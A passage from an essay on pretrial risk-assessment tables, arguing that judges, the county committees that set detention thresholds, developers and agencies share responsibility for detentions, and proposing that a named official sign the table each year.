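This changes what she can honestly tell Hale. She has to say that people with his score get into trouble at a certain rate, and that she does worse when she trusts her own impression, rather than that she looked at him and judged him dangerous. That is a real reason, and a more candid one than many judges give, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a court may jail a person only for reasons specific to him.

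### The people who chose the table

Suppose a county committee lowers the score at which its table recommends detention, which adds 300 such recommendations a year. If judges follow 46% of them, as they did with recommendations to detain in the mid-Atlantic city, 138 of these people go to jail. The judges would have jailed some of them anyway, but the committee, whose members never saw any of the defendants, probably still did more to put people in jail that year than any single judge.

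Judges can be responsible even when the committee is also to blame, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If two men push a car off a cliff together, each is responsible for wrecking it. Likewise, a judge who signs a detention order she should have questioned is no less responsible because a committee suggested it.

When people share responsibility, the practical danger is that each blames someone else. Elish describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say which of them was at fault. A risk tool involves a developer, a committee, a legislature, staff who enter the facts, and a judge, and each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented a mistake.

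We can sometimes tell who did what. New Jersey's framework still recommends detaining some defendants, which the PSA's backers now oppose, so state officials are more responsible for that recommendation than the foundation is. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is likewise responsible for removing the option to recommend release from its own software. Its officers still had to answer for each detention, but the agency had changed the advice they all received.

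A county could also prevent some of the confusion by having a named official sign the table each year. The official would state the level of risk at which the table recommends detention and estimate how many of the people it recommends detaining would have stayed out of trouble if released. To do this, the official would have to find out what the scores mean in that county, and defendants and voters would have someone to question about the answer. Tracing requires this combination of knowledge and accountability in one person. The judge would still have to answer for her decision about Hale, but she would no longer be the only named person accountable for it.
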